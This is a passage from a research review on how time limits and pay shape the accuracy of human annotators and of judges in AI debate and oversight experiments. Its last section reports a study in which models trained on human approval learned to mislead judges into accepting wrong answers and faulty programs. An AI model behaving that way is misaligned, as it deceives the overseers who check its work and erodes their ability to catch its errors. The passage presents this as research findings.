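More recent projects report times from seconds to 11 minutes per comparison, depending largely on what people have to read, watch or hear. Experts compared paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), and annotators compared pieces of music for *CMI-RewardBench* (2026). In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people judged chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), participants answered 20 two-way questions about bargaining. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large collection of general chatbot comparisons.

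Two projects required annotators to do more checking. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a source document and two long responses to a deliberately difficult question. Workers for *PlaylistEval* (2026) chose between two answers about very long videos.

| Project | Time per comparison | Pay or cost |
|---|---|---|
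| *CMI-RewardBench* | Median 13.5 seconds of listening to each piece | Not given |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Medians of 21 to 28 seconds | Agreed professional rate |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Mean 56 to 57 seconds | Not given |
| *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* | Mean of about 78 seconds per question | $1.45 for 20 questions |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 per pair |
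| CH-Wang and colleagues | Mean of about 7 minutes | Not given |
| *PlaylistEval* | Medians of 7 to 11 minutes | $8.23 an hour on average |

These projects measured time differently. The *PERSONAJUDGE* figures leave out idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, and CH-Wang and colleagues discarded unusually long or short times. Either choice can exclude breaks, but it can also exclude time people spent thinking.

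Longer comparisons did not bring higher agreement. CH-Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two options were equally popular, two annotators agreed about 73% or 74% of the time. This is almost the same rate as for the ten-minute comparisons in *WebGPT* and the much shorter ones of 2020. The tasks differ too much for this to show that extra time is useless. People probably spent longer because the material was harder, and the extra minutes may have kept agreement from falling.

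Task design can matter more than time spent. In *PlaylistEval*, one answer in each pair was intended to be better, and the interface underlined the differences between the two. Individual workers chose the intended answer 93.0% of the time. *JudgmentBench* had practicing lawyers judge legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers recovered the intended order 66.9% of the time when they compared two documents, against 54.2% when they scored documents against a list of criteria. They were more accurate when comparing, presumably because the question was easier, and they took less than half as long.

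Tools can also replace some of the time spent checking. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could use search engines and AI models. When people relabeled the same pairs without AI tools, they matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. AI labeling guided by human examples matched 87% and 77%, so its advantage was larger where there were facts to check. However, the comparison favors AI labeling because the original labelers had also used AI tools.

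Researchers sometimes choose a form of pay to discourage rushing, but bonuses for each item can still reward speed. *MMVU* (2025), a set of expert questions about videos rather than preference labels, paid annotators for their time with the stated aim of keeping them from hurrying. The base rate was $6 an hour, plus $2 for each finished question and $0.40 for each one checked. At the average of 4 minutes 12 seconds per check, the bonuses add about $5.70 an hour, nearly as much as the base rate. A checker who worked twice as fast would earn about 50% more an hour.

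Flat payments don't always make people hurry, either. The bargaining survey paid $1.45 because the researchers expected it to take ten minutes. Workers took 26.1 minutes on average, so they earned only $3.33 an hour. The pay rate for some datasets is unknown. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) says that Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs, but gives no figure.

### What quality checks can catch

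Most of these projects screened for carelessness, which is easier to detect than haste. In *PlaylistEval*, a tenth of the items were questions with obvious answers, and workers passed all 40 of these checks. Someone who always picks the longer answer when two are close could also pass them.

A requirement to give reasons is harder to evade. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) required annotators to justify 28% of their choices in writing. The researchers removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks, for problems that included pasted explanations and suspected use of AI to write them. Giving reasons can add little time if annotators do it while they work. CH-Wang and colleagues found that marking good and bad passages and labeling the reasons added only 9% to the time, since people had to read closely anyway. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, evaluators talked through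 their reasoning after choosing, and the explanations took about five times as long as the judgments.

Even people who pass such checks can be inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks and other problems, then asked ten participants to repeat some of their comparisons three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. With just 75 repeated comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Such inconsistency still makes it hard to measure the effect of a time limit through agreement, because people who change their minds this often will disagree with others a good deal at any speed.

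## A reading test checked against the clock, 2021

The effect of a time limit is easier to measure when every question has a gold answer. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had the same pool of workers answer questions about long texts with and without a limit. They wanted to test whether language models could understand a whole text, not to study labelers. They needed questions that nobody could answer by skimming, and they used the workers' time-limited answers to find them.

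The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and were mostly science fiction stories, with some magazine articles and other nonfiction. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers to read the passages and write four-option questions about them. Most of the writers had studied or taught literature or a similar subject. A writer earned an extra $1.20 for each question that untimed readers found clear and answered correctly but most timed workers got wrong.

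### Forty seconds with the passage

In the timed task, which the researchers called speed validation, workers first saw only the question and its four options, which they could study for as long as they liked. When they pressed a button, the passage appeared and they had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The passage then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose an option. A blank answer counted as wrong. Five workers answered each question this way.

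The average adult reads 238 words a minute, according to a figure cited in *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which comes to about 160 words in 40 seconds. An average passage had roughly 3,900 words, so someone reading steadily from the top would have covered about 4% of it. (*Believing without Seeing* used the figure for the opposite kind of timer, which stopped participants from answering until they had had time to read.)

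Each task contained ten questions from different passages. The hired writers wrote nine, and the researchers wrote the tenth as a catch question that workers could answer within the limit, for example by searching for a certain line to find out who spoke it. Workers received $2.25 per task plus $0.20 for each correct answer, or about $17 an hour. They got 83.8% of the catch questions right, so most of them were evidently trying and could find an answer when a quick search was enough.

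On the writers' questions, they were right only 48.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Suppose that a worker either finds the answer or guesses evenly among the four options, and let *k* be the share of answers found. Then

$$0.482 = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k \approx 0.31$$

On this simple model, timed workers found the answer to about three questions in ten.

### The same workers without a limit

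Pang and colleagues invited the same 45 workers to do untimed validation. Each task had one passage and all 20 questions that two writers had produced for it. The researchers instructed workers to read the passage carefully before answering. For each question, workers also answered three short questions about its quality, such as whether it had a single best answer.

| | Speed validation | Untimed validation |
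|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 10, on different passages | 20, on one passage |
| Time per task | 11 to 12 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes |
| Average time per question | About 70 seconds, at most 45 after the passage appeared | 2.5 to 3 minutes, including reading |
| Bonus per correct answer | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Average pay per answer, with bonuses | $0.33 | $0.73 |
| Accuracy of individual workers | 48.2% | 91.2% |

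The untimed workers read the whole passage before answering, but took only two and a half minutes per question because each reading served 20 questions. One reading takes about 16 minutes at the average speed, or less than a minute per question when spread over 20. A worker with a single question would still need all 16 minutes. The researchers therefore paid a little over twice as much for an untimed answer as for a timed one, and untimed answers were right almost twice as often. With one question per passage, the reading alone would have cost more than $4 at the same hourly rate. OpenAI's book project saved time in the same way by having labelers make several comparisons on one passage.

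The gold answer to each question was the majority choice of the untimed workers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, dropping those without a majority answer and those that most workers found unclear. The 91.2% in the table is somewhat inflated, because the workers' own votes helped set the gold answers and the researchers replaced the work of workers who did badly.

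For a cleaner estimate of human accuracy, three new readers answered each of 367 questions on 20 passages they had not seen before. Their votes did not affect the gold answers, and their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. Researchers have since reused QuALITY passages in debate experiments, where reliable gold answers are also useful.

### Why searching often failed

Pang and colleagues classed 3,360 questions (49.9%) as hard because fewer than three of the five timed workers got each one right. One was "How does Sara feel about the Chevrolet ad?" The options are that she sees it as a last chance to bond with her father, regrets reacting before she had watched all of it, is upset by its glorification of the military, or is frustrated by its treatment of a Mexican family. The second is correct. A search for "Chevrolet" would presumably lead to the ad, but a worker who stopped reading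 at Sara's first reaction could easily choose one of the last two.

One easy question is "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The options are disappointment, losing his mind, living forever, and the correct answer, being lost and alone. If the story states the fear directly, a worker would have a fair chance of finding it by looking for "fear" or "alone" near Russell's name.

The researchers also tried an automated version of keyword matching. For each option, they calculated the share of its words that appeared anywhere in the passage, then chose the option with the highest share. This method was right 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Many of the questions asked for a reason, a description or an interpretation, so the right option need not resemble the passage's wording. When three of the researchers sorted 500 questions by the reasoning they required, only 2.2% depended on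 a number and 2.4% on a location, details that a search finds quickly.

Untimed workers judged that only 26.1% of hard questions and 21.7% of easy ones needed at least a third of the passage, though they often disagreed with each other. So for most hard questions, the timed workers' difficulty was probably finding the right part of the text, which someone who has read the story once can do from memory.

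A person with a search box can do better than the mechanical rule by reading the sentences around a match. But timed workers may have simply chosen the option that sounded most plausible. In 2021, a language model trained on similar questions got 43.3% right from the questions and options alone. The timed workers may also have got some answers right without using the passage, in which case they found even fewer than three answers in ten there.

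Preference comparisons offer hurried people more surface cues than QuALITY does, such as length and copied sentences. Matching words gave no useful guidance in QuALITY, so the test is better for measuring how much a time limit lowers accuracy than for showing whether hurried people make the same mistakes. The paper does not break down the timed workers' wrong answers by option, which would help separate random from systematic error.

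### How much of the gap comes from the limit

The timed workers' poor score on the hard half is true by definition, because the researchers picked those questions for having defeated timed workers. Luck alone could produce a similar split. If every question were equally difficult, and each of five workers independently had a 48.2% chance of answering it correctly, the chance that no more than two would be right is

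$$\sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{5}{i}(0.482)^i(0.518)^{5-i} \approx 0.53$$

About 53% of the questions would then count as hard, even though all the questions were equally difficult, and timed workers would have scored about 31% on the ones counted as hard.

The questions did differ in difficulty, though. The new untimed readers scored 89.1% on the hard half and 97.0% on the easy half, so they made more than three times as many errors on the hard questions. Some of those questions were evidently difficult at any speed. Still, the 89.1% score shows that careful readers could answer most of the questions that timed workers got wrong.

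Using all the questions gives a fairer estimate of the limit's effect. Individual workers scored 48.2% with the limit and 91.2% without it, a gap of 43 points. The gap was similar for majority votes, which were correct on 50.1% of questions for the timed workers and 93.5% for the new untimed readers. A correct timed majority required at least three of five workers to choose the right option. This was strict, because two correct votes and three different wrong ones counted as a failure even though the correct option had the most votes.

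The writers' bonuses also widened the gap. Writers earned nothing extra for a question that a hurried worker could answer, and after each round they learned which of their questions had worked. An ordinary set of reading questions would probably show a smaller gap.

The gap narrowed with practice. Timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, which Pang and colleagues attribute to better search strategies. They also raised the pay by two cents per correct answer after the first round, but that is unlikely to account for a 19-point rise. Labelers who work under a time limit for weeks may therefore lose less accuracy than people who are new to it.

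The two tasks differed in more than time. A correct answer earned a larger bonus in the untimed task, and workers there could use one question about a story as a hint for another. The researchers also screened untimed work more strictly, removing anyone who fell below 75% accuracy in a round. These differences make the size of the time limit's effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain most of the 43-point gap, since the timed workers had time to read only about 4% of the passage.

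The result is harder to apply to preference labels. QuALITY's questions were factual and had one correct answer, whereas two summaries can each be better in some respect. A labeler choosing between two outputs may also need to notice only one serious error, and would be right half the time by guessing. The texts labelers read are often much shorter, too. The flea post has about 270 words, so a labeler could read more than half of it in 40 seconds.

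### Thirty, sixty or ninety seconds

In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a later experiment with short texts. They tracked the eyes of 39 adults as they read under limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds. After each text, participants did arithmetic for 20 seconds, recalled what they could and answered five multiple-choice questions. The analysis covers 32 people, after exclusions for poor eye tracking and outlying results.

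| | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 59% | 83% |
| Free-recall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Reading speed, words per minute | 192 | 166 |
| Share of words skipped | 39% | 31% |
| Rate of returning to earlier words | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Every participant read under all three limits, so differences between participants do not explain the 24-point gain. The researchers also did not use hurried readers' wrong answers to choose the questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence than QuALITY that extra time itself improves accuracy, though it involved far fewer people.

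Readers sped up by only about 16% under the shortest limit. At the speeds in the table, they would read about 96 words in 30 seconds and 250 words in 90 seconds. They also went back to earlier words about half as often. Labelers who stop rereading would probably miss more contradictions like the one about Comfortis in the flea post.

Participants in this experiment had to answer from memory, while a labeler can usually look back at the text until the limit expires. The effect on comparisons could therefore be smaller, but it could also be larger because a labeler has to read two outputs as well as the source.

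### When half an hour is not enough

Bai and colleagues used texts designed so that prior knowledge would give little advantage, whereas GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, requires a great deal of prior knowledge. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a capable person from another field could not answer them by searching the web.

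*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right. Experts who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect.

Under the same find-or-guess model, GPQA's non-experts found the answer to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%. QuALITY's timed workers found about 31%, with a fortieth of the non-experts' time. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but half an hour does not guarantee a good answer. A non-expert can look up each term in a chemistry question and still not know which facts matter or whether a line of reasoning is sound.

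GPQA's reported results do not compare different amounts of time, so they do not show that extra time was useless to the non-experts. The non-experts might have done worse with five minutes, and a few months of study would surely have helped. GPQA's question writers were also trying to write questions that people could not answer by searching the web, much as QuALITY's writers were trying to write questions that people could not answer by skimming.

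Like QuALITY's hard half, the GPQA Diamond subset was selected by how people answered the questions. It contains 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports the 65% and 34% scores for this subset, but they must be for the full test, since the expert validators got every Diamond question right.

Both sets of questions are now mostly obsolete as tests of AI. The best model in the QuALITY paper scored 55.4% in 2021, and GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when it came out. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had described GPQA as "clearly saturated", meaning that leading models scored too high for it to be a useful test. Models can therefore produce correct answers that an educated labeler could not verify in half an hour.

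A longer time limit may do little good for answers that labelers lack the expertise to judge. A labeler who is short of time may not have reached an error in a summary that they would recognize, whereas one who lacks expertise can read both answers to the end and see nothing wrong with either. That labeler still has to pick one, and the longer or more confident answer will look just as appealing after 20 minutes as after two, so extra time could leave systematic error unchanged. An experiment that finds no benefit from a longer limit may have tested people who lacked the knowledge to use the extra time.

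Experts can also run short of time. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of specialist questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) told reviewers to spend three to five minutes on each question. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes, so even those with the right training had no obligation to look for a mistake that might have taken an hour to find.

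Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured how well specialists check claims in their own fields. They recruited PhD-level researchers to judge statements from AI-written reports on questions the researchers had proposed themselves. A quarter of the statements were hidden tests with known answers. Participants knew their full pay depended on passing such tests, but they labeled only 60.8% of the test statements correctly.

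Four out of five hidden statements were unsupported, mostly because Huang and colleagues had planted an error in them. The specialists mislabeled about half of the unsupported statements if they got all the supported ones right, and about a quarter if they got all the supported ones wrong. They had the expertise and a financial reason to be careful, but checking one claim can take hours, and each report came with 40 claims.

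The specialists then reviewed evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the existing labels. Over four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden statements rose to 90.9%. The agents did much of the searching, but the specialists also reexamined disputed claims in each round, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of better evidence from the benefit of more time.

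## Judges with time limits in oversight experiments, 2022 to 2026

Pang and colleagues used a time limit to find hard questions for the QuALITY dataset. From 2022, other researchers used its questions to test whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such a supervisor usually can't check everything the system produces, and a time limit puts an ordinary reader in a similar position. A judge who has 90 seconds with a story that takes 16 minutes to read must rely on whatever help the experimenter provides.

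In most of these experiments, judges get help from a debate. Two people or AI systems that have read a story argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read it picks one. The idea dates from 2018 and rests on the hope that a false claim is easier to spot when an opponent points it out. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes this setup as a test of whether people can supervise models that have more time or information than they do. Some researchers limit the judge's time, while others hide the story and let the judge take as long as necessary.

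The judge chooses between two options that each come with persuasive text, so the task is closer to preference labeling than QuALITY's was. But each question still has a gold answer.

### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Fourteen hired writers had read the stories and argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, using up to 500 characters and one to three snippets from the story of up to 250 characters each. In the pilot, writers earned $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had argued for and $0.10 each time a judge chose a correct one they had argued for, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

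Judges could study the question and its two options for as long as they liked. They then started a timer and had 90 seconds with the full story. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the snippets and the arguments in addition to the story. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. After 90 seconds, all the material disappeared, and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose an option. A missing answer counted as wrong.

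Judges switched between the three conditions in a random and balanced order and never saw the same question twice. The accuracy figures are ranges because the researchers reported accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differed in how the wrong option was picked.

| What judges had | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 63% to 70% | 69 seconds |
| Story and snippets | 72% to 74% | 54 seconds |
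| Story, snippets and arguments | 68% to 72% | 57 seconds |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Judges with snippets were more accurate than judges with only the story and finished 15 seconds sooner, so seeing the relevant sentences helped them more than spending longer searching. Adding the arguments brought no further gain.

In one question, judges had to decide what showed that Si, a retired space pilot, was humble. The correct answer is that he didn't realize people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a sentence from the story in which Si would have preferred "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward", and presented this as indifference to prestige. Both arguments are confident and quote the story, so a judge might need time to notice that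 wanting a more valuable present isn't humility.

Reading two arguments and the average number of snippets, at their maximum lengths, would have left judges no time for the story. That material comes to about 2,200 characters, or roughly 370 words, which takes just over 90 seconds to read at the average adult speed. Half of the judges who had arguments finished within 57 seconds, so many of them probably skipped some of the text. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 51 said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them. Judges who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't. Whether they read the arguments made no significant difference.

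As long as more questions were available, the pay gave judges a reason to stop before the time limit. They received $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right, so a judge with 65% accuracy earned an average of $0.41 per question. To keep the same hourly rate while taking 90 seconds instead of 60, that judge would have had to average about $0.62, but even a judge who was always right earned only $0.55.

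Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate than faster ones. This is weak evidence about time limits because the judges chose their own pace. A skilled judge may finish early and be as accurate as a weaker one who needs the full 90 seconds. Both could improve with more time, even if average time and accuracy were unrelated across judges. Skill did vary, since judges who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others.

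### Sixty, ninety or 120 seconds

Before the main study, Parrish and colleagues tried three time limits on a smaller group of judges while the writers were still producing arguments. In the first round, every question had a 60-second limit. Some judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round. In the third round, half the questions had a limit of 90 seconds and the other half had a limit of 120.

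The limit made almost no difference to accuracy. According to the paper's main text, judges tended to be slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. According to an appendix, accuracy rose a little with longer limits, mostly among judges who had only the story, without snippets. These statements may refer to different groupings of the results. The appendix's version would make sense, because judges without snippets had the most searching to do.

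The design also mixes the effect of time with the effect of practice. No round compared 60 seconds with 120, and all the 120-second judgments came from the last round, when judges had the most experience. In the main study, judges improved by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten, enough to hide a small effect of time or be mistaken for one. The writers also learned from seeing, after each round, how often judges had chosen their answers, so misleading arguments may have become more persuasive just as judges got more time to examine them. Parrish and colleagues do not say how they decided which questions got the longer limit.

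The pilot judges were also unusually good at working quickly. To qualify, they had to do better than chance on timed questions in at least two of the three conditions and miss no more than one easy check question. People who struggled with a short limit were less likely to pass, and they might have gained the most from a longer one.

Even a perfect comparison of the 60- and 120-second limits would cover only a small part of the range that matters. At average speed, a person reads about 6% of a typical QuALITY story in 60 seconds and 12% in 120. Readers with no time limit answered 91% of QuALITY's questions correctly, choosing from four options instead of two. Accuracy must therefore rise substantially after two minutes, even if it barely changes between one minute and two.

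An extra minute could matter much more for a short text. When Bai and colleagues raised the limit for short passages from 30 to 90 seconds, accuracy rose by 24 points. An average reader could finish the flea post and its two summaries in 85 seconds. That reader would have to skip almost a third of the words under a 60-second limit, but would have time to reread the sentence about Comfortis under a 120-second limit. The pilot result doesn't mean that companies can safely cut such comparisons to one minute.

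The limit also has little effect on people who don't reach it. In the main study, judges gave more than half of their answers in every condition before the 90 seconds were up, so raising the limit to 120 seconds would have done little to change those answers.

### Longer arguments and more snippets

In the single-turn study, for every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer than judges who saw only the story. Arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer or shorter than arguments for wrong ones, so length did not indicate which answer was correct, unlike in *JudgmentBench*.

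The effect was modest because the arguments were short. The limit was 500 characters, or about 80 words, so an argument at the limit would gain about five points over one half as long. Chatbot responses can differ by hundreds of words, but this experiment does not show that the effect would keep growing at the same rate.

Each additional quoted snippet made judges 4.2 points more likely to choose an answer when they also had the arguments, and 2.8 points more likely when they didn't. When judges had the arguments, an answer with three snippets had an advantage of about eight points over an answer with one. This preference may be justified, since three snippets can contain more evidence than one.

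These figures show that judges with 90 seconds used surface cues, as the hypothesis about haste predicts, but not that the time limit caused them to. Parrish and colleagues did not report the effect of length separately for 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and no group judged the same arguments without a limit.

### Five minutes and a second round of arguments

In the single-turn study, the two writers never answered each other, so a judge had to find the flaws in a misleading argument without help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments and gave judges more time. They hired 32 judges through Upwork for a pilot and kept the 16 who performed best.

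The researchers used the pilot to decide how much time judges needed. Judges first answered without seeing the story and without any limit, using either the snippets alone or the snippets and arguments. They answered again after receiving the second round of material. Finally, they could consult the story for up to five minutes before answering a third time. The best 16 judges took these times, in seconds:

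| Judgment in the pilot | Fastest quarter took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, no story | 49 | 73 | 101 |
| After the second round, no story | 35 | 56 | 82 |
| With the story | 54 | 117 | 195 |

Three-quarters of the good judges needed no more than 101 seconds for the first-round material, and three-quarters needed no more than 195 seconds with the story. These times add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers set the main study's limit at five minutes per judgment.

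These times suggest that the earlier 90-second limit was tight for anyone who wanted to use both the arguments and the story. The median judge in the pilot spent 73 seconds on the first-round material alone and another 117 seconds once the story became available. The new five-minute limit was generous, since half the judges finished in under two minutes, but it was still less than a third of the 16 minutes needed to read the full story.

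In the main study, judges could abstain instead of choosing an answer. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

| Threshold and material | First judgment: correct / wrong / abstained | Second judgment: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, snippets | 74.8% / 17.1% / 8.0% | 74.8% / 17.5% / 7.7% |
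| 60%, snippets and arguments | 72.8% / 20.4% / 6.8% | 72.2% / 20.7% / 7.1% |
| 75%, snippets | 63.3% / 13.7% / 23.0% | 66.7% / 13.7% / 19.6% |
| 75%, snippets and arguments | 60.6% / 13.3% / 26.1% | 64.7% / 13.3% / 22.0% |

On the first judgment, with the lower threshold, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them. Excluding abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found that the second round and the threshold had no significant effect on accuracy. The arguments had no significant effect either, even though judges had more time to read them.

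If every abstention on the first judgment had been a coin flip, these judges would have been right about 79% of the time with snippets alone and 76% with snippets and arguments. That is around five points higher than in the single-turn study, where judges had 90 seconds. The extra time may account for some of the difference. But the researchers had also chosen the best half of a group of freelancers, whose backgrounds included teaching, writing and law, so these judges would probably have done better whatever the time limit.

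For the second judgment, the same judges received new material and up to five more minutes. Accuracy didn't improve with the lower threshold. With the higher one, correct answers rose by about four points and abstentions fell by the same amount, while wrong answers stayed level. The extra time and material may have helped unsure judges reach the right answer without changing the minds of those who were wrong, but the changes could also be chance. The design can't separate the effect of the added minutes from that of the added text.

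Some questions may have had no clear answer. The researchers read a sample of the debates and noticed that questions of interpretation, such as those about a story's mood, often had two defensible answers, as some comparisons between summaries do.

Several judges in the pilot said they had chosen the option with more detailed answers. They had made their first two judgments without a time limit, so time pressure did not cause them to rely on this cue, though they may still have been saving effort.

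### Judges who never saw the story

Later debate experiments removed the time limit and reported better results, but they also changed much else. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges had unlimited time to consider the arguments but saw only the short passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges could question the debaters and ask for as many further rounds as they wanted. Most of the 19 people who acted as debaters and judges had experience of competitive debating.

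The researchers still wanted to know what a judge could do with limited time and attention, so they charged for each extra round. If *p* is the probability a judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate, the judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

The penalty of 0.05 per round was small. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect a score of −0.47 before penalties, and one who is 92% sure can expect −0.40. A round that raised justified confidence from 90% to 92% would therefore improve the expected score by more than the penalty. The score counted toward a leaderboard but did not affect the judges' pay, which was hourly.

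Judges were right in 84% of debates between people, after an average of 2.7 rounds. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser who must defend one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies and needed four rounds.

Michael and colleagues list three differences from the two earlier studies that may explain why debate helped in theirs. Debaters always had to expect another reply, which made lying riskier. Judges could ask about whatever confused them. Judges also had no access to the story, so they had to pay attention to the debate, whereas the earlier judges may have learned as much from skimming the story as they could from the arguments. The researchers also used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which removed many of the debatable ones. They warn that their accuracy figures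 are not comparable with those of the earlier studies.

Judges without time limits still ended debates too soon. Of the debates they judged incorrectly, 25% ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In 8%, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. These categories overlap. The researchers suggest that their scoring had not accounted for the effort of judging another round, and that requiring judges to continue for at least one more round would prevent many early decisions.

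Debaters showed judges 3.5% of the story on average, slightly less than QuALITY's timed workers had time to read. Under the find-or-guess model, the judges found the answer to nearly seven questions in ten, compared with about three in ten for QuALITY's workers. The judges had fewer answer options, more time to think and arguments to guide them. Surely it also helped that the debaters had read the whole story before choosing which parts to show.

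Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges also never saw the story. A debate lasted three rounds and at most 900 words, and software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

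These judges had no time limit, according to a later paper that reused their judgments. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of work and 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes per judgment. An average reader needs under four minutes for 900 words. The hours may include questioning the models and writing explanations, so nine minutes isn't a precise measure of reading or thinking time. It is still far longer than the minute or so most judges took in the single-turn study.

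Two of their results suggest that debate's success did not come from extra effort by the judge. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript. Accuracy on finished transcripts also stayed between 86% and 92% across the preliminary and final experiments, one of which compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350.

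The researchers read every case their judges got wrong. In a quarter of the misjudged debates, the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence. More often, the honest AI debater had chosen poor quotations, and judges couldn't make up for that by spending longer because they couldn't see the story. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so perfect attention would have raised their accuracy by about three percentage points. The same calculation for the missed arguments in the experiment by Michael and colleagues gives about six points.

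Many of the remaining mistakes behaved like random errors. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgments per question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after a debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether pooling mainly corrected careless judges or weak debates. For a company with a fixed number of labeler hours, several moderately careful judgments may therefore be worth more than one very slow one, though neither experiment tested this trade-off.

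| Experiment | Access to the story | Time | Accuracy with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn debate | Full | 90 seconds, plus 30 to answer | 68% to 72% |
| Two-turn debate | Full | 5 minutes per judgment | 72.8%, with 6.8% abstaining |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | No limit, small penalty per round | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | No limit | 88% |

In this table, accuracy rises with the time allowed, but the least time-pressed judges also had clearer questions and stronger debates. The most accurate judges could read the least of the story, so reading time is unlikely to explain the pattern.

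### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) kept the time limit for each task fixed and compared judges' mistakes before and after the model was trained to win human approval. One group had three minutes to judge an answer to a QuALITY question and could see the story, two options and the model's argument. Another group, students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run tests on it.

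For the reading questions, the researchers trained the model separately with two reward models. One imitated the untimed judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the other learned from preferences on a public chatbot comparison site. For the programming task, an automatic stand-in for human approval rewarded programs that passed two simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Judges' errors before training | Judges' errors after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
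|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the answers and programs, but people approved of them more often. The time limit was the same before and after, so it can't explain the rise in judging errors. People's accuracy in three minutes evidently depends on what they are judging. A company that finds a three-minute limit acceptable when its labelers judge an early model can't assume it will still be acceptable after training.

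The 58.5% error rate is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Random mistakes alone would not push judges below chance, so the errors must have been partly systematic.

Judges given reading questions used the full three minutes both before and after training, and those given programs used an average of 540 of their 600 seconds before training and 558 after. Since the judges were using nearly all of their time, a longer limit might well have helped them, but Wen and colleagues did not test one.

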